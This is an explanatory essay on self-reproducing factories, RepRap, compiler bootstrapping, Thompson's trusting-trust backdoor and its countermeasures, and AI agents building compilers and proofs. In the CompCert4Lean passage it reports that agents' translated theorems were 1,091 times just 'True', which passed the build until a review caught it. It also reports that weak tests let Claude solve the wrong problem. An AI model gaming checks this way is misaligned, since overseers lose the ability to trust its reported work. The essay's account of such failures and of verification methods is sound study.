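FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes how one of the company's plants, opened in 2018, now makes robot parts:

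1. A robot picks a rough piece of metal out of a jumbled pile, using an electromagnet or a suction hand.
2. Another robot finds the piece with a camera and loads it into a machine tool. If the camera misses it, the system tries again without stopping.
3. After the cutting, a large robot holds the part and turns it while a small one removes the sharp edges.
4. An automatic system feeds parts to a measuring machine.
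5. A conveyor carries parts to the robot factory next door.

The plant has 13 groups of equipment, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots, so there are at least 52 of each. According to FANUC's company profile (2025), robots then assemble the new robots, and an automatic system carries them to a test area, where they run continuously before inspection and shipping.

It is less clear how long FANUC's operation can run without people. Machine Design's *Barely There*, citing "one estimate", gives a figure of up to 30 days, with an output of 50 robots every 24 hours. AMT's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from an American trade association, repeats both numbers. FANUC itself claims only unattended machining for "long hours", including nights and weekends. A weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning lasts about 60 hours, a twelfth of 30 days. The company's account seems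 safer to rely on, but it covers only the machining of parts.

People still do some of the work. At Tsukuba, visual inspection and screw-thread inspection are still difficult to automate. The plant controls its temperature partly to prevent heatstroke, so people evidently work there. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* shows workers and robots together assembling the spindles of one machine tool and the heavy parts of others.

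FANUC's injection-moulding machines make plastic parts for its robots, and workers help to assemble those machines. People are therefore still involved one stage back in the loop, although the robot assembly line alone could suggest that robots make robots by themselves.

FANUC has automated much of its production but still had 10,113 employees in March 2025. That figure includes sales, repair and research staff around the world, so it doesn't show how many people the factories need. FANUC's engineers still develop new robots and talk to the manufacturing departments every day. AMT thinks full automation is unrealistic for most manufacturers and advises them to consider running individual processes unattended.

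### Von Neumann's tape

Engineers measure a system's closure as the share of its own parts and operations that it can supply. FANUC lists plants that make motors, controllers, castings, sheet metal and plastic parts, but none that make computer chips or ball bearings.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine showed that full closure is logically possible. One objection, as Freitas and Gilbreath explain, was that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy. That description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever.

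Von Neumann avoided this by using the machine's tape twice, first as instructions for building the new body and then as data to copy without interpreting it. The tape therefore has to describe only the body, which includes a mechanism that can copy any tape.

Von Neumann's formal version runs on an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern on this grid that could do any calculation a general-purpose computer can, and could build any pattern in a broad class when given its description. Since the builder belongs to that class, it could build a copy of itself.

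The physical version, with its sea of spare parts, is far less complete because someone else has to make the parts. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, mention an estimate that the chassis alone would need 32,000 of them.

Engineers have since built simpler machines that assemble copies of themselves from prepared parts. In 2003, a robot made by Jackrit Suthakorn and colleagues did this in 135 seconds, with the help of three assembly stations. It was quick because it used ready-made subsystems. An earlier machine by Matt Moses used 16 types of snap-together parts, but it wasn't stiff enough to complete a copy without help. These experiments automated assembly, but not the much longer job of making the parts.

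### A factory on the Moon

In a 1980 NASA summer study, participants designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and use lunar soil and sunlight to make more factories. Nobody has built it, but they worked out in unusual detail what closure would require.

Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A factory might have all the metal and power it needs and still depend on supervisors on Earth for its instructions. It also has to make enough of each part, and make it fast enough.

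Closing one gap can open others. A factory that can't make a gear needs a gear-cutting machine, which may contain parts that the factory can't make either. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of parts, and the machines for making them add 500 new kinds. If the machines for those add another 250, and each later round again adds half as many as the one before, the total approaches 2,000. In general,

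total = starting number / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the number of new kinds of parts that each existing kind requires on average. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10,000. If it is 1 or more, the list never ends. Designers can lower *r* by using the same screws, shafts and motors in many machines.

Raw materials pose a similar problem, because some elements are rare in lunar soil. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. For three mixes of elements, between 2 and 14 kilograms would be enough for more than 90 percent closure. Full closure would take 45 kilograms for the team's own factory design, which used 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry.

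The last few percent are so expensive to make that importing them may make more sense. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", after the substances a body needs in small amounts but can't make. They included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but difficult to manufacture.

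Even a small share of imported parts becomes a large tonnage as the system grows. Suppose that every new 100-ton factory needs 5 tons of vitamin parts from Earth. In the NASA team's simple growth model, each factory makes one copy a year after the first year of setting up, so there are 512 factories in year ten. Making the next 512 requires 2,560 tons from Earth. The share is still 5 percent, but suppliers on Earth have to double their output every year to sustain that growth.

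The team also expected people to remain in factories on Earth for some time, because some tasks would prove harder to automate than planners thought and people might want to keep doing others for social or psychological reasons. Even on the Moon, it thought a few people might be the most efficient way to deal with unforeseen problems.

### A printer that prints its own parts

RepRap, the 3D printer from Bath, is a much smaller attempt at self-reproduction. It builds solid parts from thin layers of melted plastic filament. Jones and colleagues chose printing partly because it needs very little force. A milling machine needs a massive base to withstand the cutting, and it would have to make that base for its copy. They rejected printing methods that use lasers or inkjet heads because the printer probably could not make those components.

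The first RepRap printer to be copied was built with plastic parts from a commercial printer. It printed the plastic parts for a second RepRap, except for one belt tensioner, which the second machine made for itself in about 20 minutes on 29 May 2008. The second printer worked as well as the first.

A slightly inaccurate printer that copies its own plastic parts would normally add errors in every generation. RepRap avoids this because its owner can correct the machine with adjusting screws. The owner measures the results, usually with digital calipers that the printer doesn't make, so the reference standard comes from outside the machine, as Maudslay's length standard did.

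People also assembled the copy, by design. Adrian Bowyer, who invented RepRap, reasoned that machines can make objects accurately and tirelessly but are bad at handling tasks that a small child finds easy. The printer would make the parts, and people would assemble them in exchange for the other things it could print. Bowyer compared this to the way bees help flowers reproduce and get nectar in return.

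Jones and colleagues estimate that the number of printers grew from four to about 4,500 in the two and a half years from the start of 2008. They don't know how many of these came from other RepRaps, because people and companies also made related printers by other methods.

A RepRap 3D printer makes about 13% of its own parts, or about half if nuts, bolts and washers are excluded. Of every 100 parts, about 73 are these fasteners, the machine prints 13, and its owner has to buy the other 14, which include the motors and electronics.

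| How the parts are counted | Calculation | Share printed |
|---|---|---|
| All parts | 13 / 100 | 13% |
| Ignoring nuts, bolts and washers | 13 / 27 | 48% |
| All parts, if the printer also made the nuts, bolts and washers | 86 / 100 | 86% |

The last row is hypothetical, and plastic bolts might not be strong enough. But it shows how the printer could go from 13 to 86 percent without making any motors or electronic components. Counting parts treats a washer and a microchip as equal. Measuring by weight has a similar flaw because chips are very light, which also made them good vitamin parts for the lunar factory.

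Changing the design may also raise the score. Some owners replaced the rolling bearings with plain ones that the machine could print, which raised the share from 48 to 57 percent. This reduced what they had to buy, but the printer still couldn't make a rolling bearing.

The RepRap website has given the share as 70 percent and set out plans to print electric circuits, though not the chips in them. Edward Sells's doctoral thesis, *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), lists motors, cables, heating elements and some electronic components among the parts the printer is unlikely to make until the far future. Even at 94 percent, Sells would call the printer an "assisted" self-replicating machine.

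Any such percentage also leaves out the tools needed to make the parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later paper on lunar factories, requires a fully closed system to make every one of those tools as well as every part of itself. For RepRap, that would include the machines that wind the motors and draw the steel rods, and the machines that make those machines.

Closure becomes easier as the system gets larger. A RepRap, which is small enough to carry, makes about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. FANUC's factories also make their own motors and controllers. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that the industrial economy as a whole can already make every part of all its machines, because it includes the machines that make other machines, but people work throughout that economy.

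## What happens when a compiler compiles itself?

When a compiler compiles its own source code, it produces a working copy of itself, which may run faster than the original. This gain comes only once, because if nobody changes the source code, every later copy is identical to the one before it.

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler turns it into much simpler instructions, like adding two numbers or copying a number from memory. The file that contains these instructions is called an executable.

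Different lists of instructions can have the same effect, and some run faster than others. Suppose a program multiplies a width by a height inside a loop that runs 1,000 times, and neither number changes. If a compiler translates the program literally, the processor does the same multiplication 1,000 times. An optimising compiler moves the multiplication before the loop, so the processor does it once. Programmers call this an optimisation.

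### The first compiler for a language

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles. At first, nothing exists that can translate it. One solution is to write the first compiler in another language. As Rickard notes in *Self-hosted Compilers and Bootstrapped AI*, the first Go compiler was written in C and the first Rust compiler in OCaml. Both languages now have compilers written in themselves.

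In the 1950s the other language was often assembly language, in which each line stands for one machine instruction. This was slow work, so it made sense to write only a small compiler that way, for a simplified version of the new language. Programmers could then write the full compiler in the new language and translate it twice:

- source code of the full compiler → small compiler → first full compiler
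- source code of the full compiler → first full compiler → second full compiler

After that they no longer needed the small compiler.

The US Navy Electronics Laboratory in San Diego had a compiler compile itself in 1958. The compiler was for NELIAC, a dialect of the programming language Algol, and first ran on a Univac computer called the Countess. *Compilation for two computers with NELIAC* (Masterson, 1960) describes how the laboratory moved it to a Control Data computer, the CDC 1604, which used different instructions. The programmers used the Countess compiler to produce a version that still ran on the Countess but produced instructions for the 1604. They then used this version to compile the compiler again, and the result ran on the 1604. According to *A NELIAC-generated 7090-1401 compiler* (1961), a process of this kind generated every NELIAC system except the original. But someone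 still had to write the rules for each new machine's instructions.

Timothy Hart and Michael Levin, at MIT, could skip the small compiler because their language, Lisp, already had an interpreter. An interpreter carries out source code directly, without turning it into an executable first, but it is slow. In about 1962 Hart and Levin wrote a Lisp compiler in Lisp and had the interpreter run it on its own source code:

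- source code of the compiler → the same source code, running in the interpreter → compiled compiler

According to McCarthy (1985), in *LISP 1.5 Programmers Manual*, compiling the Lisp compiler with itself took more than five minutes on an IBM 7090 because the interpreter was still running most of the compiler for most of that time. Compiled programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as interpreted ones. Hart and Levin put the usual figure at about 40 in their memo, which Olsen quotes in *The First Lisp Compiler*. At that rate, the compiled compiler could have repeated a five-minute job in 7.5 seconds. Olsen adds that the interpreter was not especially efficient, which explains part of the gain.

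Hart and Levin saved the compiled version so that nobody would have to repeat the slow step. Any later correction still had to start from the Lisp source code.

Their memo, quoted in the Computer History Museum's *LISP 1.5 family*, calls it "the first compiler that has ever compiled itself by being executed interpretively". The word "interpretively" matters because NELIAC had already compiled itself without an interpreter.

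An earlier attempt at MIT shows why programmers write a compiler in the language it compiles. Blair recounts in *Structure Of Lisp Compiler* that Klim Maling had written a Lisp compiler in Lisp by 1960, but the group apparently dropped it in favour of Robert Brayton's assembly-language compiler, on the grounds that Brayton's would obviously be faster. After Brayton left, the others had trouble maintaining his compiler. They had also overlooked that a Lisp compiler written in Lisp doesn't have to stay in the interpreter, because it can compile itself and then run as fast as any other program it compiles.

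### Why repeating the process stops helping

Suppose programmers add a better optimiser to a compiler's source code. They compile the new source code with the old compiler and call the result stage 1. They use stage 1 to compile the same source code again, which gives stage 2, and then use stage 2 to make stage 3. The timings might look like this:

| Compiler | Produced by | Time it takes to compile the new source code |
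|---|---|---|
| Old compiler | an earlier compiler | 60 seconds |
| Stage 1 | old compiler | 100 seconds |
| Stage 2 | stage 1 | 80 seconds |
| Stage 3 | stage 2 | 80 seconds |

Stage 1 is slower than the old compiler because the new optimiser does more work. The old compiler compiled stage 1, so its own code lacks the new optimisations. Stage 2 does the same work as stage 1 but finishes in 80 seconds because it was compiled with the new optimiser. Stage 3 is no faster than stage 2 because it was compiled with the same optimiser.

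In fact, stages 2 and 3 are identical. If C(S) means the executable that compiler C produces from source code S, then

stage 1 = old compiler(S)

stage 2 = stage 1(S)

stage 3 = stage 2(S)

Stages 1 and 2 contain different instructions, but both were compiled from S, so they translate programs by the same rules and produce the same output from the same input. Stage 1 compiles S to produce stage 2, and stage 2 compiles S to produce stage 3, so stages 2 and 3 are identical. Stage 2 is therefore a fixed point, and further rounds would leave it unchanged.

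The argument depends on the old compiler making no mistakes and the new one always giving the same output for the same input. If a compiler wrote the time of day into every executable, stages 2 and 3 would differ even if both had been compiled correctly.

An executable is a list of numbers, so a compiler can reproduce it exactly any number of times, without the drift seen in copies of a guide screw.

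### How GCC checks itself

The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, turned the fixed point into a test. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, the standard build compiles GCC three times, as in the table, and then compares stages 2 and 3. The two should match regardless of how the user's original compiler worked. GCC's installation guide explains that a mismatch normally means stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, and asks users to investigate and report it.

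Sometimes stages 2 and 3 differ because of a fault in the original compiler. Suppose the fault makes stage 1 fail to apply one of the new optimisations. Stage 2 then works correctly, but its own instructions lack that optimisation, while stage 3's have it. A fourth stage would match the third. The installation guide suggests adding a stage as one way to work around a faulty original compiler.

A match does not prove that the compiler is correct. Suppose its source code contains a wrong rule for dividing negative numbers, and GCC never divides a negative number while compiling itself. Stages 2 and 3 will agree perfectly, and both will mistranslate other people's programs. Two metal plates that fit each other can both be curved for much the same reason. GCC's developers therefore also keep a large suite of test programs. (Even a fault that is absent from the source code can survive, if an earlier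 compiler passes it on.)

The build can also make GCC faster using information that isn't in its source code. It first produces a version of GCC that counts how often each of its parts runs. That version compiles GCC as a trial, and the build uses the counts to arrange the final compiler's instructions better. In experiments with GCC 3.3, this made the compiler about 7 percent faster at compiling C programs. A second round would presumably add little, since the counts would be much the same.

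A script can run the whole build, including the comparison, without human involvement, so the loop is closed for self-reproduction. It did not close for self-improvement, because people had to think of new optimisations and write them into the source code. Without new optimisations, the process stops after one useful round, which is why Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the compiler as an example of self-improvement that runs out.

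A faster compiler helps its programmers a little, since they wait less. In the example, stage 2 saves 20 seconds per build compared with stage 1, so a programmer who rebuilds the compiler ten times a day saves a little over three minutes. That won't do much to speed up the search for the next optimisation.

### How fast did people improve compilers?

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. The estimate was partly a joke about Moore's law, which people often describe as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months.

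Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, explains the calculation. Take some typical programs, compile them with the optimisations switched on and then off, and compare the running times. Proebsting assumed that the optimised programs would run about four times as fast, and that researchers had been working on compilers for about 36 years. The doubling time is

years × log 2 / log(speed-up)

which gives 36 × log 2 / log 4 = 18 years, or about 4 percent a year. Scott points out that Proebsting picked the numbers 4 and 36 to arrive at 18.

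Scott then ran the test on a 600 MHz workstation with two standard sets of programs. Optimisation made ordinary programs 3.3 times as fast on average, and scientific programs 8.1 times as fast. If the research began in 1955, speed doubled about every 26 years for ordinary programs and about every 15 years for scientific ones. Scott estimated the gain from better hardware at 60 percent a year.

This method probably understates the progress somewhat, because a modern compiler uses some clever techniques even with its optimisations off. It also averages the gain over the period, so it can't show whether most of it came early.

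A more direct test is to compile the same code with an old compiler and a new one. *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), by the programmer zeux, does this with 2010 and 2020 versions of Clang, the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler. By Proebsting's estimate, code from the newer version should have run about 1.5 times as fast. It ran only 10 to 20 percent faster on most tasks, and slightly slower on a few. The newer version also took about twice as long to compile with optimisations on. If code gets 15 percent faster in ten and a half years, its speed would double in about 52 years at that rate.

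The author calls this an informal evening's experiment. Its weakness is that the test code was a graphics library its programmer had already tuned by hand, so the compiler had less to improve. Still, it is some evidence that the easier gains came first.

Critics of Proebsting's estimate mostly object to what it measures. Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015) notes that some optimisations later move into the hardware, so their gains are credited to hardware. The computer scientist Bill Pugh, whom Scott cites, argued that nobody would turn down a 3.3-fold speed-up, and that optimisation also lets programmers use convenient features that would otherwise be too slow.

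John Regehr, who works on compilers, makes a similar case. Regehr concedes that progress is "excruciatingly slow", but argues that good research often makes a style of programming practical, such as arithmetic on whole numbers of any size, instead of speeding up old programs. A test that uses only old programs misses this kind of gain.

The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein went further than Proebsting and argued that optimising compilers were dying. In his view, a program spends nearly all its time in a few places, where an expert should tune the code by hand, and the speed of the rest hardly matters. Regehr, in *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, replies that such experts are scarce and expensive, and that hand-tuned code costs more to maintain. Almost everyone who uses a computer benefits from the few thousand people who work on compiler optimisation.

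Regehr is right that compilers are worth improving, but none of these objections shows that the improvement is self-sustaining. Proebsting suggested that researchers might do better to work on programmer productivity.

### Machines that search for better code

By the 1980s, programs had begun to search for optimisations automatically. In *Superoptimizer* (1987), Henry Massalin described a program that takes a short piece of machine code and tries other sequences of instructions, shortest first, until it finds one that gives the same results. The program found a way to compute the sign of a number (minus one, zero or one) in four instructions without jumps, using tricks that few programmers would think of.

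This works only for very short code. If there are 40 possible instructions at each position, there are about 2.6 million sequences of four instructions and 6.6 trillion sequences of eight. Checking is also difficult, because a sequence can pass many tests and still fail on some other input. Later superoptimisers often use a solver, a program that can prove that two short pieces of code produce the same output for every input.

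Souper is a program that searches for optimizations that compilers miss. Sasnauskas, Regehr and colleagues reported in 2017 that people had added some of its suggestions by hand to LLVM and Microsoft's C++ compiler. When the researchers let Souper apply its findings automatically while compiling Clang, the resulting Clang was 4.4 percent smaller. Souper had therefore found improvements to a compiler and applied them to that same compiler, but it could find only the kinds of small change that its designers had built it to look for.

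Compilers also make many decisions by rules of thumb. For example, a compiler can decide to replace a call to a short routine with a copy of the routine. This saves the time of the call but may make the program bigger, and it's hard to predict when copying will help. In 2021 Google engineers described MLGO, which replaces LLVM's hand-written rule for this decision with a neural network. They trained it to make programs small, and it produced executables up to 7 percent smaller. The engineers still decided which rule to replace, what to reward and which programs to train on.

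In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev treated writing machine code as a game. It added one instruction at a time and earned a reward if the finished routine sorted numbers correctly and quickly. It found a routine for sorting three numbers that took 17 instructions instead of 18, and one for five numbers that took 42 instead of 46. DeepMind reported speed-ups of up to 70 percent on short lists and about 1.7 percent on lists of more than 250,000 items. Engineers translated the routines into C++, and maintainers accepted them into LLVM's standard library.

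Sorting suits this approach because a sorting routine can be tested completely. A routine that only compares and moves numbers treats 1, 2, 3 the same way as 10, 20, 30, because only their order matters. Counting ties, there are 13 possible orders for three numbers and 541 for five, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Nobody can test a whole compiler this way, because there is no limit to the number of programs it might have to translate.

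### A compiler by sixteen AI agents

In February 2026, AI agents wrote an entire C compiler. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes how 16 copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for two weeks without internet access. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000, which Carlini says is a fraction of what it would have cost to do the work personally.

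The result could compile a working version of the Linux operating system for three processor families. It also compiled several large programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, and passed 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

The agents had no manager. Each one picked a task, created a small file to claim it, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and started again. This went well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. Linux was harder because it was one huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

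Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference standard. A new test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If Linux then ran, the randomly chosen files were fine. If it failed, at least one of them had a problem, and the test could narrow the search by switching some back to GCC. If one file out of 1,000 has the problem and each test halves the number of candidates, ten tests are enough. Different agents could now work on different bugs. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took another technique.

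With GCC as a reference, the agents could do much of the diagnosis themselves, but this works only when a trusted compiler for the same language already exists. The reference compiler can show where a new compiler goes wrong, but not how to make a compiler better than GCC.

Even with all its optimisations on, the agents' compiler produced slower code than GCC with all of them off. It used GCC for one early step in starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that step came to more than 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished executable, were still unreliable. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke things that had worked.

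People still had important work to do. Carlini chose the goal and some of the design, then spent most of the effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When the agents made a new kind of mistake, Carlini wrote a test to catch it. Carlini explains that the tests had to be nearly perfect because otherwise Claude would solve the wrong problem.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code later that month. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes him as saying it looked more like "a competent textbook implementation" than an experimental research compiler. Lattner also thought that design and stewardship become more important as AI takes over writing code.

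The project did not close the compiler loop either. The agents wrote their compiler in Rust, but it compiles only C, so it cannot compile itself. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same task. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, though it couldn't compile any large real program. The next model, Opus 4.6, produced one that could compile Linux. That improvement came from Anthropic's work on its models, and the compilers contributed nothing to it.

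## How can people trust a compiler built by its own predecessor?

People can trust a compiler built by its predecessor if they check it against something the predecessor didn't produce, such as a second compiler, a starting program small enough to read, or a mathematical proof. Reading the compiler's source code is not enough, because the predecessor can add a fault that doesn't appear there.

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), how a compiler can inherit information that is missing from its source code. He began with a harmless example. The C language has short codes for characters with no visible symbol, such as a line break. Suppose programmers want to add one for the vertical tab, which computers store as the number 11. They first have to write 11 in the compiler's source code. Once they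 have compiled that version, its executable contains the number, so they can replace the 11 in the source with the new short code. Every later compiler gets the number from the executable before it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

A malicious addition can spread in the same way. Thompson altered a C compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, the result also accepted a password he had chosen. A second alteration made the compiler put both alterations into any new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, because the altered executable would add them again each time.

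*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Paul Karger and Roger Schell described the danger ten years before Thompson did, in a security review for the US Air Force. Thompson tried his version of the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed it.

The computer runs the compiler's executable, which may not match its source code. Recompiling the source doesn't help if the only compiler available is the suspect one. GCC's comparison of stages 2 and 3 doesn't help either, because an altered compiler would put the same addition into both. An ordinary test would reveal the fault only if someone happened to type the secret password.

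A person could in principle read the executable, but Wheeler considers this impractical because compilers are large and change often. Thompson had also altered the tool that displays machine code so that it hid the addition.

Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves. He added that he could have hidden the fault in other tools, or in a processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find. Taken literally, his conclusion means that people can trust almost no software. Later answers are less demanding, but each depends on assumptions.

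### Compiling the compiler twice

David Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler with a separate origin. Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler later worked out the assumptions it depends on, proved that it works under them, and tested it.

Call the suspect executable A, its source code S and the second compiler T. In the simplest case, A's makers say they built it from S, using a compiler that also came from S. The check then has four steps:

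1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. An altered compiler can pass this step too, but a failure shows that the checker has the wrong source code or settings.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result stage 1. Its instructions will differ from A's, because T translates programs in its own way.
3. Compile S with stage 1, and call the result stage 2.
4. Compare stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

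If A has no hidden additions, compiling S with A produces A again. Stage 1 follows the same rules as A, so stage 2 is identical to A, just as GCC's stages 2 and 3 match. If A does have a hidden addition, stage 2 lacks it because neither S nor T supplied it, so stage 2 and A don't match.

The second compilation reduces the comparison to checking whether two files are identical, which any computer can do. Comparing stage 1 with A directly would be harder because they are different executables, and no general method can decide whether two different executables do the same thing.

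The method assumes that T has no hidden addition that affects this job. T can be slow, lack many features or be malicious in other ways, but it must handle every language feature that S uses. The compiler that S describes must always give the same output for the same input. The checker must also trust the computers and the program that compares the files.

A match shows that A corresponds to S. It doesn't show that S is harmless, so people still have to read the source code, but now they know it is the source of the program that actually runs. A mismatch is harder to interpret because it could come from a hidden addition, a bug in T or something as trivial as a date stored in the file.

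Wheeler tried the method on four compilers. It detected a deliberate addition of this kind in a small Lisp compiler. It also worked on GCC, but only after he and a colleague found out why several earlier attempts had failed.

T is used only as a check because it may produce slow programs or lack features that people need. Keeping it separate also means an attacker has to alter both compilers instead of just T. Other people can repeat the check with their own compilers, including ones they never publish.

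### Starting from 357 bytes

*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) credits Thompson's lecture with prompting later interest in reproducible and bootstrappable builds. With a reproducible build, everyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets an identical executable, so outsiders can confirm that a published program came from its published source. But if they all use the same altered compiler, they will all get the same altered executable.

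Every chain of compilers begins with an existing executable, called the seed. Bootstrappable builds aim to make the seed small enough for a person to inspect. GNU Guix, a free operating system based on Linux, once started from about 250 megabytes of executables, which its developers called "practically non-auditable". Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) reports cutting the seed to 357 bytes, about 700,000 times smaller.

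The seed is a program called hex0, which turns pairs of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F) into bytes. Its own source code is 714 such digits, with comments that explain the instructions. The digits match the executable byte for byte, so a person can check the program by hand without trusting a compiler.

The rest of the chain is source code. Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which helps build the next, and several steps later the chain produces a simple compiler for part of the C language. That compiler builds Mes, a program of about 5,000 lines that can run a second C compiler. The second compiler builds TinyCC, a small compiler that leads to an old version of GCC and then to newer ones. More than 22,000 software packages trace back to the seed.

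People had to build this chain by hand, and parts of it were awkward. GCC's source code, for instance, has required a C++ compiler since 2013, so they had to build a much older version of GCC first.

They also have to trust some large programs outside the chain. In 2023 Guile, a 25-megabyte program about 73,000 times the size of the seed, ran the first build steps. Every step also ran on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Thompson's point about microcode applies to the processor too. A readable chain protects users only if somebody reads it, because an attacker could also put a fault in a stage's source code.

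### Honest mistakes

A compiler can exactly match its source code and still translate programs wrongly because its programmers made a mistake. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that searches for such mistakes by generating random C programs.

Csmith generates random programs but not their correct output. The researchers therefore compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two compilers' versions print 7 and a third prints 9, the third compiler is probably wrong.

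The comparison works only if the program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation, such as reading past the end of an array, after which a program may do anything. It also leaves 52 kinds of choice to the compiler. Much of the work on Csmith went into avoiding programs whose output depends on any of these.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that 1 came out greater than 255.

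GCC and LLVM already had large test suites, and adding random programs to them hardly increased the share of the compilers' code that the tests ran. Presumably many of the bugs were in code that the existing tests already ran, but those tests didn't combine language features in the ways needed to trigger the bugs.

### What a proof of correctness covers

CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof that it translates correctly. Its developers wrote the proof in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), a program that checks every step of a proof. The first version took about three person-years of work over five years.

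The theorem guarantees that the assembly code CompCert produces behaves as the source code specifies, provided that CompCert finishes compiling the program and the program never does anything the C standard leaves undefined (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*). Unlike a test suite, the theorem covers every program that meets these conditions.

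Yang and colleagues also tested CompCert. They found six bugs in the part that first reads and simplifies the C code, which the proof did not yet cover. Two more arose because CompCert's specification of one processor left out the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce numbers that were too large, which the assembler rejected. They found no bugs in the parts that optimise programs, where other compilers had many. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and Csmith could no longer make the newest version produce wrong code.

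Monniaux and Boulmé later reviewed all the known problems and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the code that writes out the final instructions. A related version of CompCert, for example, sometimes printed the instruction "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. Users also have to trust the assembler, the linker and Rocq itself.

A proof can't show that the specification says what people meant. People wrote the C standard in English, and CompCert's developers translated it into formal definitions. They also described what each processor instruction does, and some of those descriptions were wrong because they left out registers (the processor's small storage slots) that certain operations overwrite. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But a programmer could have added an optimisation that stored needed values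 there, proved it correct and still produced wrong code.

Engineers who need CompCert's guarantee can avoid the extensions that its proof doesn't cover. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants that uses CompCert and avoids all of them.

### When AI agents write the proofs

A proof assistant checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, so people can let an AI system write one without trusting the system. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), a language model proved one step of another compiler correct, using a template and human guidance.

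In *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one expert directed AI agents that moved the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean, another proof assistant, in about six weeks. The agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction, and most of the others organised the work. The agents had the original proofs to follow, so the six weeks are not directly comparable with the original three person-years.

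Before the main work on the proofs began, a review by other agents compared the translated theorems with the originals and found that 1,091 of the translations were just "True". The software had built without errors, and Lean would have accepted a proof of each one because "True" is always provable. The agents did much of the checking as well as the proving, but they checked against statements that people had written.

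An agent then spent 24 hours improving the new compiler. Programs compiled with the improved version ran in 11.7 percent less time than those compiled with the original CompCert, though that figure includes any difference that existed before the agent started. The correctness theorem still held, so nobody had to review each optimisation to check whether it broke the translation.

### Why independence matters more than the amount of checking

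People now have far less machine code to inspect, and they no longer have to invent every test or write every proof. More of their work is now reading source code, writing specifications and finding out why two results differ. They also have to choose what to compare a compiler with, and a bad choice can make any amount of checking useless.

Suppose one compiler in 100 contains a hidden addition. If two compilers have separate histories, the chance that both contain one is 1 in 10,000, and the two additions would also have to produce identical results for a comparison to miss them. If a single tool processed both compilers and could have altered both, the chance is 1 in 100 again, and repeating the comparison does not reduce it. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that a tool shared by both sides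 can defeat both diverse double-compiling and reproducible builds.

Programs written by different people may not fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different programmers write programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that his method looks for deliberate additions, which two compilers are very unlikely to share by accident. For unintentional mistakes, the best evidence comes from Csmith. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, perhaps because compilers represent programs so differently during compilation. But their test would have missed a mistake that every compiler made.

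Somebody has to find out who wrote each compiler, what code it reuses and which tools built it, because comparing two executables can't show whether the compilers are independent.

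## Which parts of chip design did computers take over?

Computers took over most of the drawing, the translation of designs into circuits, and the arrangement of parts on the chip. People still decide what a chip should do and whether it is ready to manufacture. They also do much of the checking, which takes about half the time on a typical project. AI systems have recently begun to help with the checking and to redesign some circuits.

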